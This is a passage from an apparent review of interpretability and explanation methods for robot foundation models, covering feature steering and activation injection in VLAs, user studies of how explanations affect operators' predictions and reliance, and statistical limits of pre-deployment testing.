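Only steering and injection test whether internal activity causes behaviour. A network that always sends the hand to 40 cm may still compute where the mug is, so a probe could read the mug's position even though the movement does not depend on it. Grant and colleagues found something similar in π0.5. A probe identified the kind of instruction the model had received, such as a normal one, an empty one or one starting with "do not", with over 99% accuracy. But when they told the model not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

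As with masking, these tests need a comparison, usually a random change of the same size. Even then, experimenters learn only what the activity can do when they alter it, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

### Memorised and general features

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, split the activity of π0.5 and OpenVLA into features and measured how widely each one occurs. They classed a feature as general if it turns on in many different episodes, such as whenever the gripper grasps something, and as memorised if it stays on throughout a few nearly identical episodes. Most features were memorised. Training on small robot datasets increased memorisation, while training on DROID, a large and varied collection of recordings, led to more general features.

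How many general features a model seems to have also depends on the method. Swann and colleagues averaged the activity for all parts of the image and instruction before splitting it into features. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), Ahmed, Nag and colleagues split the activity for each part separately. They also listed possible feature names in advance and kept a name only if it was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was on in new runs. In OpenVLA, some names passed this test even on a task that was not used to fit or name the features. No names for individual neurons passed the same test.

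An engineer who repeats the procedure will get a slightly different set of features. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted the autoencoder for OpenVLA twice from different random starting values, the two versions shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

### Turning features up

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots without training an autoencoder. Part of each layer computes

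Σ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is how active neuron i is for the input x, and wᵢ is the fixed list of numbers it adds to the activity. Because wᵢ has the same format as the model's final output, an engineer can read which words it favours. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons that favour words such as "fast" or "slow" and set all their fᵢ to one constant value.

In simulation, they steered OpenVLA using groups of 10 or 20 neurons. The hand moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, though in some set-ups there was almost no difference. They then tested the method on a real UR5 arm with π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but the results for "high" and "fast" were much like those with no intervention. Steering random neurons also made little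 difference, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering.

The speed test was weaker than it sounds because Häon and colleagues computed the steered movements from the camera images but let the arm carry out only the unsteered ones, so nobody saw steering slow the arm down. They also warn that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A speed limit on the motors remains a more dependable way to keep a robot slow near people.

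Ahmed and colleagues found that a feature's name can correctly describe when the feature is active and still mislead an engineer who uses it to steer a robot without testing it first. In OpenVLA, turning up a named feature moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, turning up the feature that is active before movements in one direction had the opposite effect. The share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, whereas with random features it was 48%.

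Steering can also change which object a robot fetches. An ordinary autoencoder may split something continuous, such as a position in space, into many separate features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead represents each feature with several numbers. In one test, researchers changed two or three features to redirect the robot from the object named in the instruction, such as an apple, to another, such as a banana. The robot put the other object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials, compared with 75.0% for ordinary features. The researchers also changed where the model located the objects, but tested this only on the first predicted movements.

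Grant and colleagues report that two other methods have worked on real robot arms. In a later version of their study, Swann and colleagues steered π0.5's choice of object while the instruction was empty. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used probes to calculate the smallest change that would produce a desired result, and changed both the grasp and the choice of object.

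### Replaying one task during another

If a bowl always stood in the same place during training, steering a "bowl" feature cannot show whether the robot goes to the bowl or to the place. To find out which, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activity during task A and injected it while the model was given a different scene and the instruction for task B. The arm should move towards a bowl in the new scene if the activity represents "fetch the bowl", and repeat the path from task A if it represents a path to fixed coordinates.

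They tested five VLAs and ACT, a small model without language, in over 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. To decide which task a movement a followed, they computed

D = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B),

where a_A and a_B are the movements from undisturbed runs of the two tasks, and the cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction. A positive D means that the movement was more like task A. The main results leave out near-ties, with D between −0.05 and 0.05.

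| Model | Episodes | Followed task A, without ties | Followed task A, with ties | Completed task B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | – | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The ties matter a great deal for X-VLA because they make up 60% of its steps. GR00T's result depends more on the choice of measure. When Grant and colleagues compared the hand's velocity instead of the commands, only 6.7% of GR00T's movements followed task A. SmolVLA's figure combines two very different results. The model followed task A in 78.6% of cases after injection into the part that produces movements, but in 25.6% after injection into the part that processes images and words. Injection did not change ACT's output at all, so that test provides no evidence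 either way.

A random change of the same size made π0.5 follow task A in only 22% of 50 runs, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. The injected activity therefore contained a path, and the arm followed it to where task A's objects would have been.

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. Injecting activity recorded during a block-stacking task made the arm reach for the blocks in all 26 runs in which the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they injected activity from the toy task while the instruction was to stack blocks, the arm completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grip it. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the hand went to the old position and closed on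 air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

These 50 runs are less informative about ordinary use than they seem. The injection overwrote the last two of 18 layers in the part that produces movements, so the camera image could hardly affect the result. π0.5 starts each movement from random numbers. In simulation, when Grant and colleagues also reused the random numbers from the recorded run, the model returned exactly the recorded action. They reused them on the real arm too, so that experiment came close to playing back a recording. Without the injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

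Undisturbed runs are better evidence that π0.5 depends on fixed positions. The LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects suggest this, as do some of the simulated runs by Grant and colleagues. In one long task, π0.5 failed all 25 runs in one series of random starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring series. An overall success rate would not show that the failures were concentrated in one series.

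### What an average can lose

Engineers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the activity's variance it reproduces. Grant and colleagues showed that a robot can fail at nearly every attempt even when this score is high. The robot model π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time and has separate activity for each. The researchers averaged this activity over the 50 actions, passed it through an autoencoder and wrote the result back into the network. The autoencoder kept over 95% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. When they processed each action's activity separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

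Suppose, for example, that one number in the activity is 1 for the action that opens the gripper and 0 for the other 49 actions. Its average is 0.02 whether the gripper should open at the fifth action or the forty-fifth. Even if an autoencoder reproduces that average perfectly, the robot no longer has the information it needs to open the gripper at the right time.

How engineers put the result back also affects the robot's success rate. In the tests above, the result replaced the original activity. When Grant and colleagues instead kept the original activity and added only their edit, the success rate with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% for X-VLA, in one small test for each model. They did not try this with π0.5. An explanation based on averaged features should therefore include the robot's success rate when it runs on those features, as well as the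 share of variance.

### Which words affect the movement

OpenVLA-OFT had a 96% success rate in LIBERO's object tasks without an instruction, but an empty instruction lowered π0.5's success rate on the same tasks to 31.6% and SmolVLA's to zero. An earlier version of the study by Grant and colleagues, which covered three models, had concluded that vision "completely dominates" language. The larger study found that the extent of this dominance varies between models as well as between scenes.

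Injection can also supply a missing goal. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler. In one layer of the part that processes images and words, they added the average difference between the activity for the real instruction and the activity for the filler.

| What π0.5 received | Completed the chosen task |
| --- | --- |
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
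| Filler and the change | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random change of the same size | 6 of 150 |

Similar edits worked on three of the other four VLAs, but not on OpenVLA-OFT. The experiment shows that editing that layer can give the model its goal, but there was no competing instruction, so it does not show that an engineer could override one this way.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked at individual kinds of words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions. Some versions had synonyms or more general words, some had "left" and "right" reversed, some named an object that was not in the scene, and some were empty. To find out where in the network the words matter, they ran the model with the altered instruction and restored the original activity in one layer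 ℓ at a time:

effect(ℓ) = M(altered, layer ℓ restored) − M(altered).

M is the error of the predicted movement compared with the demonstration. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to empty instructions. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T it had about the same effect as using a synonym. This is consistent with the behaviour of the simulated arm that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing. An operator who asks for a product that has run out should not assume the robot will stop.

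The study can show that a word affects the movement, but not that the model understands the word. When Wulff and Cangelosi changed "left" to "right", a model that correctly switched to moving right would get a large error, because the demonstration went left. They used only recordings, so no robot carried out the altered movements.

Most of their results come from a faster calculation that estimates the effect from gradients, as some attribution methods do. For GR00T, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the exact effects in the layers tested. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, and the estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign in several layers. The layer-by-layer results are therefore much more reliable for GR00T.

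### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Features can also help a developer find the recordings from which a robot learned a behaviour. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* identifies a feature in π0.5 that is active when the arm has missed an object and is trying again. The researchers used it to find such moments in the DROID dataset, then trained a new policy that did not learn from them. This removed only 1.38% of the training signal.

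To test the new policy on a real arm, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before it reached the object and timed how long it took to reopen. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds according to the paper's table, and from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds according to its text. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it is large either way. In 20 ordinary runs, the new policy succeeded every time and was about as fast as the original, so an operator would not have noticed the problem until the arm first missed a grasp.

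### From a finding to a rule for operators

When a gripper closes just short of a bowl, somebody watching cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues built a program to tell such cases apart. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is off, the program reports an early decision to close. It adds up measurements of the named features to get a failure score s, so the change from a normal run splits exactly into one part per measurement:

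s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

Here zⱼ is a measurement (such as how long a feature has been on), wⱼ is its weight, and the bars mark averages from successful runs. A language model then writes a short diagnosis from the features that contributed most.

The diagnoses mostly agreed with the record of features but often gave the wrong type of failure. They were right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures in simulation, and for 3 of 8 on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. An operator who acted on these diagnoses would usually fix the wrong thing. A fixed rule that read the same record did about as well in simulation, so the language model was not the main problem. On the real arm, features for holding the lid sometimes activated briefly even though the hand had never grasped it.

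Grant and colleagues offer simpler rules for models with separate parts for understanding and movement. They suspect the part that produces movements if the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and the part that processes images and words if it never commits to a movement. An engineer can use these rules to decide where to start looking. However, the rules are based largely on faults the researchers introduced themselves, and it is unclear how often they would be right about ordinary failures.

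Even a correct finding about the network still has to be turned into an instruction for operators. Suppose engineers establish that dark tiles activate a "shelf" feature in the canteen arm's network, and that the arm releases cups when this feature is active. Somebody still has to test real tiles to find out how dark a tile must be and whether shadows have the same effect, and then write "Keep the arm away from dark floor areas" in the manual. The finding makes these tests quicker to plan, because the engineers know what to vary.

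Most operators could not do this work themselves. It requires access to the running network, which a supplier may not give, and a lot of computing. Grant and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on powerful graphics processors. As with reasoning traces, the supplier has a reason to restrict access, because overwriting the network's activity can redirect a robot's arm.

The program by Ahmed and colleagues, like the question-answering program by Hayes and Shah, can report only what is on its list. Removing a feature may have no effect simply because other features contain the same information, so an engineer who switches off the "shelf" feature and sees no difference cannot conclude that the arm ignores the shelf. When Grant and colleagues removed single features, nothing changed in 28% of cases for SmolVLA and in 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

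Findings from one model may not apply to another, as π0.5's reversed steering shows. Häon and colleagues found that a neuron's meaning can also shift between tasks. Even for one type of model, a new robot and setting can make an autoencoder useless. Grant and colleagues trained one on X-VLA's activity in LIBERO, where it reproduced 99% of the variance in the first layer. When X-VLA controlled a different simulated robot, the autoencoder reproduced only 34% in that layer and none in the middle layers. A supplier that retrains the canteen arm's model would have to check its features again before anyone relied on them.

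## What explanations do to people's predictions and decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useless to an operator who misreads it or has no time to use it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to some people but not others and compare what the two groups do. They seldom do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), of which only 16 included a user study.

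### Predictions, causes, interventions and trust

Predicting a robot's next action is the easiest ability to test, because experimenters can stop a recording and ask, as in Endsley's test of situation awareness. To test whether people can find the cause of a failure, experimenters produce the failure themselves, for example by hiding an object, so that they know the right answer. Testing whether people step in at the right moment takes a robot that sometimes fails. Experimenters need to count both missed failures and unnecessary stops, because an operator who stops the canteen arm before every grasp will miss no failures but will also keep it from shelving any cups.

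Trust is simpler to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but more trust is not always better. Suppose the canteen arm succeeds with 98% of plastic cups and 50% of glasses. An explanation that makes the operator trust it more with both will raise the questionnaire score and probably lead to more broken glasses. People can also be satisfied with an explanation without learning anything from it.

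Towers and colleagues tested how closely people's opinions of an explanation match its usefulness. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. For each explanation, 100 people recruited online picked the agent's goal from these four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

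| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 | Correct when "very confident" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Map of the parts of the image that mattered | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

Participants thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. Those who felt very confident after reading it were right even less often. With the map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people thought the player that was trying to lose a life was eating dots. The map may still have been faithful. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread such maps when the things they expect to matter for a goal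 differ from those the network uses.

Trust ratings can also depend on the person's own luck. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments with a simulated robot that enters buildings first and advises a person whether to put on protective gear. The robot's readings and advice were scripted, so people who worked with the same version got the same advice. Even so, those who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra correct choice. This is a correlation, but it holds after accounting for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice.

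People may not notice their trust changing. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, gave supervisors a second task to do while watching the robot, and inferred trust from their behaviour. An explanation affected this measure of trust at first, but the effect faded over several trials. The supervisors' survey answers did not show these changes.

### Predicting how a robot opens a bottle

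Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, measured trust and prediction in the same people. They taught a Baxter robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. The robot combined two models. A planner learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A touch model predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot opened significantly more bottles with both models than with either alone. The touch model was particularly useful for a cap that has to be pinched in the right places.

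The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups and showed them videos of one successful and one failed attempt. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. Everyone rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle from 0 to 100. Next, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

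| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live picture of the forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary after the attempt | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live display of the planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planned steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The written summary produced the lowest trust of all, so a company that measured only trust would have rejected it. Yet people who read it predicted the robot's behaviour significantly better than those who got no explanation.

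Edmonds and colleagues conclude that what makes a robot perform best need not be what makes people trust it most. Their results support this for the separate parts of the system, since the touch model helped the robot but the picture of the forces had no significant effect on trust or prediction. The whole system shows no such conflict, because the robot opened the most bottles when it used both models, and the combined display also had the highest scores.

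They also treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, which seems wrong to me as a general rule.

An operator can correctly predict what a robot arm will do and still have no reason to trust it, for example if the prediction is that it will drop every glass. Part of the gain in prediction may also come from shared wording, because the display of planned steps used much the same names for actions as the test did. The display could be faithful only because a planner helped to choose the actions.

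### Rules that people can read but not check

The case for readable policies assumes that people who can read a rule can also work out what a robot will do under it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time. In the canteen, a specification might be

F[0,30](cup above shelf) ∧ G[0,30](speed < 0.5).

F means "at some point" and G means "always", so the cup must be above the shelf at some point in the first 30 seconds, and the hand must stay below 0.5 m/s throughout. The formula is easy to read, but to judge whether it is good enough, somebody has to think of runs that obey both rules and still go wrong. For example, the arm could carry the cup slowly over the shelf and drop it on the other side.

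Siu and colleagues gave 62 people 30 such problems each, set in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or could not be satisfied at all. On average they were right 45% of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with 33% for random guessing. They tended to approve the rules, and when the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Approving rules that allow a loss is the more dangerous mistake for anyone who has to approve a robot.

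Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Participants who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science such languages come from, did somewhat better. But they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described such rules as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

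Making people work through examples did not significantly improve their accuracy in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 55 people and only two possible answers. Before approving a specification, people in two of the three groups had to draw three routes on the grid that obeyed it and won. Before rejecting one, they had to draw a route that obeyed it and lost. These groups took 36 and 40 minutes and were 66% and 67% accurate, while the group that drew nothing took 20 minutes and was 62% accurate.

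The drawings suggest why some people approved unsafe rules. People who wrongly approved them were more likely than those who correctly rejected them to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find good runs, but three good runs do not rule out bad ones. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

This task is harder than most decisions an operator makes, because it covers every run the rules allow. An operator who only has to predict the next movement might do better with the same rules. But a supplier that provides a readable policy should not assume the buyer will spot the policy's flaws.

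### Finding what went wrong

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether lay people could find the cause of a failure. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow an action, or Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where s is the situation and a the action. The researchers also trained one to work backwards:

Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ).

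This model takes the action the robot should have taken and the situation that action would have led to. It then draws what the world should have looked like beforehand for the robot to choose that action, and people can compare the drawing with the real scene.

The robot was simulated, and its task was to gather ingredients and make coffee. The researchers changed something in its surroundings so that it failed, and 70 people watched videos of four such failures. Everyone also saw four snapshots from each run, and 37 people saw a drawing next to each snapshot. Participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations.

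| What the researchers did | Correct with drawings | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed an object that the task did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a necessary object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The drawings more than doubled the share of correct answers, and people took no longer to answer. The case in the top row is the most similar to the canteen's dark tile, because in both the robot depended on something that should not have mattered. Hardly anyone worked this out without the drawings, and almost three quarters of people missed it even with them.

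The robot was unusually easy to explain in this way because Singh and colleagues deliberately trained it in a fixed environment, much as the arm was trained only with the mug at the 40 cm mark. A drawing of what the robot expected was therefore roughly a drawing of its training environment. A photograph of that environment might have worked equally well, but no group received one. A robot trained in thousands of kitchens has no single training layout to use for comparison.

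People who saw the drawings also trusted the system more, although they had watched the robot fail four times. Their greater trust may be reasonable if they were thinking of the error reports, but it would be a poor reason to leave the robot unsupervised. Singh and colleagues expect that people could use the drawings to rearrange a room so that the robot succeeds, but did not test this.

Knowing why agents failed one task can help people predict what they will do in the next. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map on which a group of learning agents had failed a task, with an explanation of which conditions the agents had not met. Participants then tried to predict the agents' behaviour on a second map. Overall, they answered better with the paper's new explanations than with a simpler kind that described each agent separately.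 The new explanations also distinguished conditions that certainly applied from those that only might.

### Learning from a robot, and teaching it

Operators could also learn a policy by practising. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a method from mathematics lessons, in which pupils correct wrong solutions. In one of the two grid worlds used, a robot delivering a package must either cross mud or go around it. People had to work out from demonstrations how many extra steps the robot would take to avoid the mud.

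All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations. During practice, one group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and the third corrected a wrong route and explained the error. Thirty people returned a day or so later for a second test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other got slightly worse, and the thesis's abstract presents this as better retention. But the differences were far from statistically significant, and the results supported none of the six hypotheses. With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

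The difficulty of the policy had a clearer effect. People did much better with the delivery robot than in the other grid world, where the costs of different routes were closer together. Every group saw demonstrations, so the thesis cannot show how much people learned from them.

Explanations can also help people teach a robot. Merker and colleagues had 12 people guide a real Franka arm that was learning to carry a mug. The arm asked for demonstrations without giving a reason, showed the path it would take before asking, or named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. After watching the path, people often misjudged which feature the arm had not learned, but when the arm named the feature, they nearly always concentrated on it.

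When the arm named a feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the arm gave no reason and by 0.016 after it showed its path. The gain depended on the program giving extra weight to the named feature, on the assumption that people had paid attention to it. Without this weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the arm had named the feature. When the program weighted all three groups of demonstrations the same way, the differences between them were not significant.

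The experimenters also made sure the arm always named the right feature, so the study does not show what happens when it names the wrong one. People found the work about equally demanding in all three cases. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the path, and two preferred no guidance.

### Advice that people follow or ignore

An operator who reads "lifting glass, grip is firm" has to decide whether to let the arm continue. Researchers call it overreliance when the operator accepts a message that is wrong. They cannot detect overreliance from either how often people follow a robot or the share of decisions that are correct.

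Suppose a robot's advice is right with probability p. People follow right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. If there are only two options, the probability of a correct decision is

C = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

Suppose a decision is correct when a person accepts a robot's right advice or rejects its wrong advice. If an explanation raises the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice by the same amount d, the share of correct decisions changes by (2p − 1)·d, where p is the share of advice that is right. This change is positive for any robot that is right more than half the time. With p = 0.8, raising both acceptance rates from 70% to 90% increases correct decisions from 62% to 74%. But people now accept 90% of the wrong advice instead of 70%, and they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Studies should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

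In one experiment with the scouting robot, reported by Gurney and colleagues, the robot learned from its mistakes and advised people at 45 locations. People did not follow its advice more often when it explained only the reason for it. When it also explained what it had learned from the last result, they followed the advice significantly more often and made significantly more correct decisions. The increase came mainly from advice not to put on protective gear. If that advice was wrong, the person died in the simulation, whereas unnecessary gear only wasted time. Without separate figures for right and wrong advice, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement.

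In the other experiment, one version of the robot had a faulty camera and was right 80% of the time. People made better decisions with this version when its explanations were better. Some explanations listed what each sensor had found, so a person could in principle notice that the camera kept missing armed people.

Research on AI advice outside robotics has measured overreliance more directly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether right or wrong, and did not improve their combined performance with the system.

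People do not always accept more of a system's output as they get used to it. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes a model that displays its intermediate judgments and lets people correct them. Lay participants made fewer corrections over time when these judgments were right, but continued to make about two per case when they were wrong. This suggests that participants noticed a difference, although the number of corrections does not show whether they made the right ones.

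### When checking is worth the effort

Accepting a robot's message without checking it can be sensible. Let q be the probability that the message is wrong, h the probability that a check reveals the error, L the loss it would prevent and c the cost of the check. Checking pays if

q·h·L > c.

Suppose 4% of the canteen arm's messages about its grip are wrong, a check finds half of these, and a broken glass takes five minutes to sweep up. A check then saves 0.04 × 0.5 × 300 = 6 seconds on average, so a two-second look at the grip force is worth the time, but reading an explanation for 90 seconds is not. If somebody's hand is under the glass, the loss from a wrong message is much larger, and even a slow check is worthwhile.

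Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 people and a simulated AI that suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and checking the explanation was easier than solving the maze. The difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake also affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

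Designers can also force people to think, such as by making them decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that this reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least. Forcing people to work harder does not help if the work is unlikely to reveal the error. In Hurley and colleagues' study, drawing three successful routes roughly doubled the time people spent on each specification, which raised c but did little to raise h.

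An operator should be able to check a good explanation quickly against something visible. If the explanation is "I am holding a plastic cup" and the cup is glass, the operator can see the mistake at a glance, but they can't check "I am confident in this grasp" by looking.

### Which explanations helped, and whom

| Study | People | Robot or task | What improved significantly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
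| Edmonds and colleagues | 150 | Videos of a real robot | Predicting the next action, except with forces alone |
| Singh and colleagues | 70 | Simulated coffee-making | Finding the cause of a failure |
| Gurney and colleagues, learning robot | 159 | Simulated scouting | Decisions about advice |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Real arm | The learned reward, with suitable weighting |
| Towers and colleagues | 100 | Video game | Recognising every goal, with the video only |
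| Hurley and colleagues | 55 | Game on a grid | Nothing |
| Narayan | 39 | Two grid worlds | Nothing |

Most of the explanations that worked contained the answer in nearly the form people needed. The planned steps showed people what usually comes next, and people could compare the drawing of the coffee-making scene with the real one. The earlier tests of critical states and of narrated decision paths fit this pattern. People did badly when they had to infer the answer, for example a goal from a coloured map or a possible loss from a set of rules.

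None of these studies set out to recruit working operators. Experience might make people better at using explanations, but those who knew formal methods were overconfident, so this needs testing. Only two of the studies used real robots, and in one of these people watched videos.

None of the robots ran on a VLA either. The two world models in the coffee experiment had 25 million weights each, compared with billions in a VLA. Counterfactual explanations show a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently, so they would suit an operator who wants to know what to change. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them to learned policies only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

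A company could fill part of this gap with its own staff. Ten operators could each watch 40 recorded grasps, ten of which ended in a drop, with the explanation on screen for half of the drops and half of the good grasps. Each recording would stop just before the result, and the operator would choose "stop" or "continue". Across all operators, this gives 50 viewings of drops with the explanation and 50 without. If operators stopped a share of the drops at least 20 percentage points higher with the explanation, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. It would suggest better prediction only if they did not also stop many more of the good grasps.

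## Tests before use, failure detectors during use and records after an accident

Operators mostly ask for predictions, and a prediction can be right even if nobody knows why the robot behaves as it does. A company that doesn't know why the canteen arm drops cups can still run it a few hundred times and count the drops, install an alarm that sounds when a run looks likely to fail, and keep recordings in case somebody gets hurt.

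### What 300 good runs prove

Suppose the arm shelves 300 cups without dropping any. If it drops each cup with probability p, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still gives the series a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so p is about 1%. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 1,000 cups a day, a bound of 1% still allows ten drops a day. It would take 3,000 clean runs to get the bound down to one drop a day, and a single drop in those runs would raise it again, to about 4.7/n.

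The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that later conditions match those of the test. A buyer learns much less from 300 cups from the same tray on one sunny morning than from 300 cups spread over a month. Failures can also cluster in a few starting layouts, as Grant and colleagues found for π0.5, and a test that misses those layouts will make the robot look more reliable than it is.

A supplier can also get a clean series by repeating the test enough times. An arm that drops 1% of cups has a 5% chance of passing any one series of 300, but a 63% chance of passing at least one series out of 20. The buyer should ask for the results of every series, including the failed ones. After retraining, the count has to start again, because the new model may respond to a different cue.

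### From test results to operating limits

Operating limits are the conditions in which a company allows its robot to work. Makers of self-driving cars call them the operational design domain. Suppose the canteen accepts a drop rate of at most 2%, and the supplier has these results:

| Conditions | Drops in the test | 95% upper bound | Operating limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry plastic cups, daylight | 0 of 300 | 1% | Allowed |
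| Dry plastic cups, evening light | 0 of 30 | 10% | Not allowed before more tests |
| Dry glasses, daylight | 3 of 60 | 12% | Not allowed |
| Wet cups | Not tested | None | Not allowed |

The arm never dropped a cup in evening light, but 30 runs are too few, as it would take 150 runs without a drop to bring the upper bound on the drop rate down to 2%. If the supplier pooled all 390 runs, the overall drop rate would be below 1%, which would hide that the arm drops one glass in 20.

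An operator must also be able to check whether the limits apply. Operators can see whether a cup is plastic, but they can't tell by looking at a room whether images of it resemble the training data. The supplier can also only set limits for conditions that somebody thought to test. Nobody would test 300 cups over a dark floor tile without a reason to suspect the tile, but an attribution map that highlighted the tile could provide one.

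Results from another site are a weak basis for setting limits on a robot's use. According to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried a published version of π0 meant for their type of robot arm. It failed every preliminary run in their laboratory, and they had to train it further on 20 of their own demonstrations before they could use it.

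### How a score becomes an alarm

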